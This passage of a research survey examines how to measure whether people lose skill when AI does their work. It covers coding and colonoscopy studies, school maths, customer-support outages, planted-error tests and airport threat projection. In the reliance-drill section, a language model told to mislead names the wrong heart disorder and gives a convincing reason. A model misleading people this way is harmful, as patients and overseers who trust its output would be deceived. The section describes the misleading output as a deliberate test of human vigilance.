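| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

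People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those with no AI. However, participants chose how they worked, and the groups are tiny. The 86% comes from two people, who may have been unusually curious or able. Testing whether asking for explanations protects learning would require randomly assigning people to do it.

The experiment could not have measured the "erosion" of understanding that the paper's discussion mentions, because the participants had never used Trio and had no skill with it to lose. It shows that people learned less in an hour with AI than they would have without it, which is a small-scale version of never-skilling. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, likewise treat the experiment as evidence about how skills form rather than how they deteriorate. To study deskilling, researchers would need to test developers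 who already knew Trio well, before and after a period in which AI did their Trio work.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it could not show how much either group would retain. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warned that people who do well at the end of training may perform inadequately some months later. AI also does not always impair learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had been given an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

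### What a test for overseers should cover

An overseer's test should sample noticing, diagnosing and taking over, since Casner's pilots were nearly perfect at the first and much weaker at the others. For an engineer who oversees AI-written changes to a refund service, it might include these items:

| Part of the work | A question to answer | A task to perform |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | How can two refund requests interfere with each other? | Find the fault in an unfamiliar change, with no AI review to consult |
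| Diagnosing | What would the records look like if a refund had run twice? | Work out from the records why some customers received too much |
| Taking over | In what order should the parts of the service be shut down? | Shut down a test copy of the service and write the repair by hand |

Some of the faults should be unlike anything in the training programme. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better in the simulator than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

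Gan and Gan argue that a measure of checking ability should refer to a particular kind of error and show whether people can detect it without the automated checker. The examiner must also decide what other help to allow. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that a test with web search measures a different ability from one without it, even if neither allows AI. It makes sense for an employer to allow whatever help the overseer would have during a real failure, such as the manuals and the company's own records.

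Examiners also need to make sure that people don't use AI when they aren't supposed to. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it. Explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25%, so the researchers moved to a platform where they could record people's screens. The recordings showed that people were also scrolling between questions to find clues to the answers. The researchers then spread the questions over separate pages.

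### Measuring change fairly

To detect deskilling, an employer needs a baseline score from before the AI took over the work, and should give the later test under the same conditions. In the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, the average loss was 0.94 standard deviations when the setting and procedure stayed the same and 2.07 when they changed. The second figure is rough because only four results came from changed conditions, but moving a test from a quiet room to a busy office could produce an apparent decline. If AI agents already do most of the work, a test today can still serve as a baseline for future losses, though not for those that have already happened.

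A perfect score makes a poor baseline because people continue to get faster after they stop making mistakes. Two engineers who both find every fault may differ greatly in how well they know the code. The examiner should include harder items and record time as well as accuracy. Otherwise, a reviewer who now needs forty minutes for a task that once took ten will appear to have lost no skill.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of AI from other changes, but it does not replace the baseline. Suppose reviewers who use AI and reviewers who work without it both score 60 in January. In December, the AI group scores 60 again, while the others have improved to 70. The AI group is now 10 points behind, but its score has not fallen. Trattner points out that in any comparison with people who continued to practise, a group can do worse than they do without having declined.

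People who see the same questions twice may remember the answers, so the employer needs parallel forms, versions of the test with different items but equal difficulty. Similar-looking questions can differ greatly in difficulty, so the employer has to pilot both forms first. The usual safeguard is to give half the group form A followed by form B, and the other half the reverse. If B is five points harder and everyone takes it second, a group whose skill has not changed will appear to have lost five points. With the order split evenly, the difference cancels out in the group average, though not in any one person's result.

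Parallel forms do not remove practice effects, because taking any test is practice and people may relearn a rusty skill during it. *Procedural skill retention and decay* identifies this as a problem in retention research. An engineer who misses the first two faults and finds the next eight has probably warmed up during the test, and her average score would not show how she would have performed in a sudden failure. Examiners can address this by scoring the first few items separately.

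Repeated testing over a year has a similar effect. An employer can measure it by randomly assigning some reviewers to take the test every quarter and others to take it only in January and December. If the first group scores 62 in December and the second scores 57, the extra tests probably raised scores by about five points. The employer may welcome this because the tests have helped keep people in practice, but the score of 62 would overstate the skill of reviewers it had not been testing.

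## Performance after the AI is taken away

Even a well-designed test takes people away from their jobs, and they may try harder than usual because they know someone is scoring them. Removal studies use the job itself, or a task like it, as the test. Researchers let people work with an AI system, then take it away and measure how well they do the same work alone. This unaided performance matters for any overseer who may have to take over from a failed system.

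Removal studies differ in what they compare unaided performance with, and each comparison can mislead in its own way:

| Comparison | What it can show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same people without AI, before it arrived and on AI-free days while they still use it | Whether performance changes during exposure | The cases or the workload may have changed too, and people may relax on AI-free days |
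| The same people without AI, before it arrived and after it has gone | Whether a change outlasts the exposure | The same changes in cases and workload, and people may regain skill while researchers are still collecting data |
| People randomly assigned to work with or without AI, all tested without it | Whether the AI caused a difference | The AI users may have learned less rather than lost anything |
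| The same workers before they had AI and during unplanned outages | How people cope with a sudden failure | Outages may come at unusual times, and workers also improve with experience |

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known study of performance after AI is removed concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancerous, so the endoscopist removes them. AI detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

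*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. The examination date then determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after it. It excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to let staff get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

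Before they had the software, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The odds, meaning colonoscopies with an adenoma divided by those without, fell from 226/569 (0.40) to 145/503 (0.29). This is an odds ratio of 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists, the ratio was 0.69. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 0.53 to 0.89.

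A commentary in the same journal called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The detection rate fell, but it is less clear that AI caused the fall or that the endoscopists lost any skill.

### Other explanations for the fall

The detection rate depends heavily on how many of the patients have adenomas. In the Polish study, endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. Between the two periods, the median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical appraisal of the study, Zhou (2025) thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She adds that the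 paper does not make clear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. The researchers also did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

The patients probably changed because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. But the workload may have risen much less than these totals did, because they exclude the screening colonoscopies that the centres had stopped doing.

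The results with AI also make it more plausible that the later patients had fewer adenomas. In the second period, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the first. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight points. If the patients had been similar in both periods, endoscopists with AI should have beaten their old rate.

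Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already made the endoscopists worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists who worked unaided in each trial had previously used AI. The suspension of screening affected the whole country, so if detection rates also fell in early 2022 at Polish centres that never installed the software, the change in patients would be the better explanation.

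Some of the fall could also be due to chance. The rate fell by 12 points at the centre where it started highest (39.7%) and by less than one point at the centre where it started lowest (21.7%). Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the rate fell most at the best centres, but it could explain the overall fall only if the four centres together had an unusually good autumn. Rates from earlier years would show whether they did.

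The other outcomes changed less clearly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which are usually larger and more likely to become cancerous, was almost the same (0.062 and 0.063). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls these results hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss, but the conflict is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas fell by about 20%, about the same proportion as the detection rate. Endoscopists who had lost skill might also still find large adenomas while missing small ones. And advanced adenomas were so rare that the data cannot rule out a fall of nearly half.

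### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may still have had all their old skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Deskilling is also an unlikely explanation because they kept practising without AI. The researchers counted 648 colonoscopies done without it in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first.

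Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is mostly about effort. They suggest that people who come to rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. The study has no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Shorter withdrawal times would have suggested haste, since an endoscopist who hurries will miss adenomas that she could easily recognise.

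In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists' skills may have shifted rather than simply declined, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. That may be harmless while the software works, but a hospital would still need someone who could spot polyps when it failed. The study did not measure the skills that would have improved, so it cannot show whether skills shifted in this way.

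In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say trials must determine whether the effect is real. That description is fair, and more cautious than much of the discussion of the study.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the software away altogether in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics all worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, and together they did 5,013. Six had done more than 1,000 before the study, and seven between 100 and 1,000.

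The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to confirm what kind of polyp it was. The odds ratios below compare the last phase with the first:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
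| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI, and the experienced ones did not.

The less experienced group's rate rose by more than four points, although its odds ratio stayed close to 1. The rate rose partly because three members who had started with below-average rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so they contributed little to the group's total. The simple average of the seven individual rates fell from about 32% to 30%. The odds ratio is the better guide because it takes account of who did each colonoscopy.

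A flat result for these seven people could still mean that AI had slowed their learning. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve in that time. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, and they cite a study in which trainees' rates levelled off after 300 colonoscopies. But they had no comparison group that never used AI, so they could not measure how much these endoscopists would have improved without it.

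Results for individuals were too noisy to show who had declined. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three had lower rates after AI and three had higher rates. One endoscopist's rate fell from 36% to 29% and another's rose from 14% to 28%, but chance alone could plausibly have produced either change.

The difference between the Polish and Norwegian results could be due to chance. The interval for the Polish endoscopists' odds ratio, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with the 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegians, and a true odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both. Dividing the Polish ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.74, with an interval of about 0.54 to 1.03, which includes 1 (no difference). From a starting rate of 28.3%, the Norwegian interval is consistent with anything from a fall to 23% to a rise to 31%. The Norwegian study therefore found no deskilling among experienced endoscopists, but it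 could not rule out a fall almost as large as Poland's.

### Colonoscopy in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years. There were 53 of them, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The centre installed detection software in half its examination units, and the endoscopists worked both with and without it throughout. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

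The researchers divided the endoscopists by whether they had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the software arrived. Without AI, the group with the higher detection rate continued to improve, and the other group showed no significant change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal that published the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also acknowledges that the study covered one centre, left out beginners and had developers of the software among its researchers. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. This improvement could have hidden a harmful effect of the software, and without a group that never used it, nobody can tell how much faster the endoscopists might have improved without it.

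Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that endoscopists in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and in 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. They also warn that AI could make the adenoma detection rate a worse measure of quality. The rate predicts later cancers probably because careful endoscopists find more adenomas. If software adds tiny adenomas to the count but doesn't make endoscopists more careful, the rate may rise without any improvement in patient safety.

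The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other. The cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so an endoscopist would hardly need software to see them. The researchers think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. This is plausible, but it weakens their study, because unmeasured differences between patients could affect the detection rates too. But such differences could have hidden a decline in unaided performance only if they grew over the three years, and there is no particular reason to think they did.

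### Could the effect be temporary?

Pedersen and colleagues suggest why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps using AI makes people worse at working without it, and the effect fades once they give it up. The three studies differ in other ways as well:

| Study | What counted as a find | AI use during the unaided work | Change in unaided performance |
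|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | An adenoma of any size | Continuing, about three months | Fell by six points |
| Pedersen and colleagues | A polyp of 5 mm or more | Ended | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | An adenoma of any size | Continuing, three years | No decline |

The Japanese result counts against the suggestion. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, for much longer than the Polish ones, and their unaided performance did not decline. If continuing use were enough to lower unaided performance, they should have got worse too, unless their growing experience made up for it.

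The choice of outcome could explain the difference between Poland and Norway, even if the Norwegians did not recover any skill. Detection software mainly helps people find small growths, so these may be what they start to miss when they work alone. Even in Poland, the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. The Norwegians could have been missing more small polyps after the AI was taken away, and the study would not have shown it because its measure ignored polyps under 5 mm.

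The Norwegian study also never measured the endoscopists without AI during the phase when they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore have no evidence that their endoscopists ever got worse, and so none that a decline wore off. The experienced ones may not have relied on the software much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The suggestion that the effect wears off is reasonable, but neither study tested it.

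A trial could test for deskilling by randomly assigning experienced endoscopists to use AI for six months or not at all. Both groups would work without AI on scheduled days during those months, in the first week after the AI group stopped, and two months later. The researchers would record withdrawal time and have everyone search the same recorded colonoscopies, in which experts had already located every polyp. If the AI group did worse at first and then caught up, the effect would be temporary. If its members hurried in the clinic but did as well as the other group on the recordings, the problem would be effort rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would spend time both with and without AI.

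A temporary effect would be less reassuring for an overseer than for an endoscopist who gives up AI permanently. When software fails without warning, the people who take over have been using it until that moment. If endoscopists needed two months to recover, their hospital would have to manage with their reduced performance during that time. Performance on AI-free days during continuing use is therefore the more relevant measure for a sudden failure, although it can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort.

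In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. For colonoscopy, the evidence does not firmly establish that there is an effect.

### School mathematics

Random assignment solves the problem of changing patients and workloads. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and the students practised problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. The school had already placed students in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three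 conditions for the practice period.

One group had only textbooks and notes. Another could also use a chat program much like ChatGPT, based on the language model GPT-4. The third had a tutor based on the same model, with instructions to give hints rather than answers. Its instructions also contained the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

During practice, students with the ordinary chat program scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the chat program scored 17% lower than those with only books, about 27 out of 100 compared with 32. The tutor group did about as well as the students with only books, so its advantage in practice produced no measurable gain in learning.

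When the researchers asked the chat program for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do significantly worse on exam problems when the program had made more reasoning errors on the matching practice problem. The researchers think it more likely that students used the program as a "crutch", copying solutions without working out how to reach them, than that they learned the wrong methods from its mistakes.

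The exam counted towards students' grades, so students in every group had a reason to try. This makes reduced effort a weaker explanation than it is for the endoscopists. The students who did worse had probably learned less during practice. The students had met the topics before, and some may have understood them well, but the researchers did not test what they could already do just before each session. Like Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers, this one therefore shows reduced learning rather than lost skill.

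### Fractions and giving up

Most adults learned fractions at school, so an experiment on fractions comes closer to testing an existing skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on American adults recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3 and harder ones with several steps. Half could use the language model GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They removed the model without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

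The second experiment repeated this with more people and a short test beforehand. The third used reading comprehension questions. These are the results on the final three problems, which everyone did without AI:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions 1 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions 2 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
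| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion rule in their first experiment biased the comparison. They excluded anyone who had not solved at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. As a result, they dropped 26% of the participants without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based the exclusions on the test taken beforehand, which makes its results more trustworthy. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

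Two explanations are more plausible than anyone forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just solved a dozen problems themselves and seen the correct answer whenever they made a mistake, so they had refreshed a rusty skill while the AI users had not. The AI users may also have tried less hard once they lost the AI.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. But people who have no idea how to solve a problem are surely more likely to skip it, so the two are hard to separate. Still, each extra skipped problem means at most one fewer correct answer. In the second experiment, AI users skipped about three more problems in every hundred and solved about six fewer, so skipping can explain at most half the gap in correct answers. The proportion is similar in the other two experiments.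 The rest of the gap consists of wrong answers, which could come from less practice or less care.

Reduced effort is a more convincing explanation for the reading results. Five practice questions are unlikely to make an adult a noticeably better reader, so missing that practice should have had little effect on the AI group. Yet their solve rate was 13 points lower, and they skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the other group. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage that quickly.

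Performance also varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done similarly on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI. People who were less interested in the task may therefore have been more likely to ask for answers.

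The researchers tested everyone immediately after taking the AI away, so they don't know whether the difference would last an hour or how it would develop over months of daily use. The experiments do show that unaided performance can drop within minutes, before any skill has had time to decay. An employer who switches off an AI system and sees worse work that afternoon should not assume that their staff have lost skills.

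### Customer service during outages

The strongest evidence that people can keep what they learn from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. On average, agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

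Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied how agents performed during software outages, when the AI assistant gave no suggestions. Agents were still more productive during outages than they had been before the firm introduced the assistant. The gains were larger for agents who had used it for longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. If following suggestions had simply replaced thinking, these agents should have struggled most during the outages.

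The agents were doing their normal jobs, so unlike participants in an experiment, they had no reason to treat an outage as a test. Agents improve with experience anyway, which could explain some of the gain over their earlier performance. Experience less obviously explains why the agents who had followed the advice most closely gained more, though eager learners may have been both more willing to take advice and quicker to improve.

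Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, compares this result with the Turkish one. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer responds and soon handles another case, while a student who copies a solution may skip the practice the exercise was meant to provide. Tsipursky presents this as a hypothesis, since neither study randomly assigned people to use AI in these different ways. The Turkish tutor that gave hints offers some support because it removed the harm, but its students ended up no better at mathematics than those who had worked from books.

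The outages mostly provide evidence about how beginners learn. New agents had the most to gain from seeing good replies, and an average across thousands of agents could hide a loss among the few who were already excellent. Experienced endoscopists had much less to learn from their software, so they could have become worse even though new support agents improved. Besides resolving customers' problems, an overseer has to notice bad suggestions, and the outages could not test this because the agents had no suggestions to check.

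## Detecting planted errors

Many overseers spend far more time checking an AI system's work than doing it in the system's place, so they need to be able to find its errors. This is a different skill from doing the task unaided, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other. A benefits official who spots an absurd score may be unable to work out the right one. An engineer who writes sound payment code may still approve an agent's faulty code because it is tidy and follows a design whose weak points she doesn't know. The right criterion for people who check outputs is therefore how well they tell wrong ones from correct ones, while unaided performance remains the right criterion for people who have to take over when a system fails.

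When a reviewer approves a faulty change, usually nobody knows until it causes harm, so her employer cannot count the errors she misses in daily work. A planted error is a known error that the employer places among the items she reviews to see whether she finds it.

### The sensitivity index

A reviewer can raise her catch rate simply by rejecting more. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", corrects for this:

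d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a d' of 0, however many errors she catches.

In the earlier example, a radiologist reviewed 1,000 AI-written reports, of which 40 were wrong. Suppose her hospital then warns its staff about AI errors and tests her again a year later:

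| | Wrong reports caught | Correct reports rejected | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 75% | 5% | 2.32 |
| Second year | 34 of 40 | 144 of 960 | 85% | 15% | 2.07 |

Her catch rate rose because she became more suspicious, and she is, if anything, slightly worse at telling good reports from bad. She caught four more errors but rejected 96 more correct reports. If her d' had stayed at 2.32, she would have caught about 36 of the 40 errors while rejecting that many correct reports.

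The index separates skill from suspicion cleanly only if wrong and correct outputs vary equally in how suspicious they look to the reviewer. It also has no finite value for anyone who catches every error, because z(100%) is infinite, so a test must include some errors that good reviewers miss.

### Testing the reviewer and the checker

Gan and Gan build a test protocol around this index for people who review work with the help of an automated checker. The organisation first specifies the kind of error that reviewers must catch and the information they would still have if the checker failed. It then collects cases that the reviewers have not seen and that independent experts have already judged. If natural errors are too rare, it plants errors of that kind in work that the experts have verified. The score applies only to the kind of error planted, so an engineer who finds every race condition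 may still miss a leaked password.

The same people review cases with the checker and without it, and the organisation also scores the checker alone. Gan and Gan illustrate the arithmetic with an invented organisation whose false-alarm rate is always 5%. The figures for its checker alone follow from their model:

| Who reviews the cases | Errors caught | d' | d' squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no training in the task | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
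| Trained reviewers without the checker | 50.0% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| The checker alone | 80.4% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Trained reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

If the reviewers and the checker draw on independent evidence and the reviewers use all of it, their squared d' values add up: 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96. If the reviewers caught 85% of errors with the checker instead of 91.1%, their squared d' would be about 7.2, and nearly 1.8 of the checker's potential contribution would be lost. This could happen because the reviewers' evidence overlaps with the checker's, or because the reviewers defer to the checker when they should trust their own judgment. A checker that reports only pass or fail would also cause some shortfall, because its output leaves out its level of confidence.

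Unlike the total, reviewers' results on the errors that the checker misses can show which explanation is right. If reviewers find those errors when working alone but overlook them when they can see the checker's "pass", they are deferring to the checker.

To estimate how well skill lasts, the organisation repeats the unaided test with new cases and records how much practice and training each person had in between. It can then calculate what share of the earlier skill survives without either. Gan and Gan use that share to calculate how much skill to hold in reserve for a failure. Noise in the earlier score makes retention look worse than it is, so they recommend splitting each test in half and using one half to correct for noise in the other.

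The tests have to be large. With 100 wrong and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d' is about 0.25 for the reviewers in the table, so a reviewer who scores 1.65 could plausibly have a true value from about 1.15 to 2.15. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a reviewer at the bottom of that range catches 31% of errors and one at the top catches 69%. A reviewer who rejects 5% of 100 clean cases makes only five false alarms, too few to estimate the rate well. Using 400 clean cases reduces the standard error to 0.16.

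In the illustration, one period without practice would lower d' from 1.65 to about 1.53. Two 200-case tests cannot detect this drop in one person, because the standard error of the change between them is about 0.35. The standard error of the average change across 100 reviewers would be about 0.035, small enough to detect the average loss. The radiologist's fall in d' from 2.32 to 2.07 is also well within sampling error, because each year included only 40 wrong reports.

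### Does checking skill carry over to new claims?

Trattner proposes a protocol for people who use AI to judge whether claims are true, such as fact-checkers. After a baseline test, researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. One group sees the AI's verdict before judging each claim. A second sees the evidence and must judge the claim before seeing the verdict. A third practises without AI, and a fourth spends the same time on something unrelated. After a delay of, say, 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI.

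The protocol yields two comparisons. The "epistemic transfer effect" is the difference in delayed scores between two kinds of practice. The "tool-removal cost" is how much better people do with the AI than without it immediately after practice, when researchers randomly switch it on or off.

In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both later judge 70% of new claims correctly, compared with 60% for people who did not practise. Having the AI available adds 20 points. This extra accuracy is "on loan" because the AI group keeps no advantage over people who practised alone. The group did learn something, though, since it does better than people who did not practise.

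Neither number measures deskilling, which would require comparing the delayed scores with the baseline. A large drop in performance when the tool is removed may just mean that the AI is very good.

The delayed test also measures how well people judge claims, which is not quite the same as how well they catch an AI's mistakes. Measuring the latter requires an AI that is sometimes wrong. Trattner recommends making the AI's advice wrong on some claims, independently of how hard they are, and reporting the responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

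### Reliance drills

Both protocols take place away from ordinary work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting errors in the job itself. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly worsens its AI system's output and checks whether the user accepts it. An investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. The language model GPT-4o Mini usually attributed a particular heart sound to the correct disorder, but when instructed to mislead, it named the wrong one and gave a convincing reason.

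The organisation decides what kind of mistake to plant, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm and helps the people who failed. If it is unclear how bad a mistake must be to matter, the organisation can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which go undetected. An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic but the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues would allow doctors to suspend drills in an emergency and would confine nuclear command drills to a training environment.

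The main example is a doctor who checks AI-drafted emails to patients. In about one in a thousand emails, the model adds a small but important medical error, and the system blocks the email if the doctor tries to send it. Companies already test staff in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails.

At that rate, a doctor who sends 50 emails on each of 230 working days a year would face about 12 drills a year and need almost nine years to reach 100. Pooled results could show that a department misses too many errors, but each doctor would have far too few results to measure a decline in skill. Drills also need a count of the good drafts that doctors reject or needlessly rewrite, because a doctor who distrusts every draft would otherwise pass every drill.

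Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A failed drill does not establish over-reliance, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without AI. To find out, the employer would have to give the doctor similar questions with no draft to approve.

### Fictitious threats in real luggage

Airports have planted errors on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. The security screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately shows her whether it had planted one. EU rules require further training for screeners who find too few of the planted images.

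In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these planted threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups, as long as the screeners found fewer than 90% of them on average. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable for decisions about individuals, required between 357 and 728 threats in six months, but the average screener saw 345.

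To check validity, the researchers compared screeners' scores on planted threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the items in 79% of these tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

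This is unusually good evidence that planted errors measure something real, since few indicators of oversight skill have faced such a test. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues report that one study found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

But both measures in the airport study are catch rates. A screener who stops every doubtful bag will find more planted threats and more real ones, so part of the relationship may reflect a readiness to stop bags rather than skill. Buser and colleagues could not calculate d' because the airport's system counted all rejected bags without separating out false alarms, and many of those bags contained too much liquid or electronics that the passenger should have taken out. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) studied a system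 for checked luggage that inserted X-rays of whole bags. Such a system can also insert bags known to be harmless, which makes false alarms measurable.

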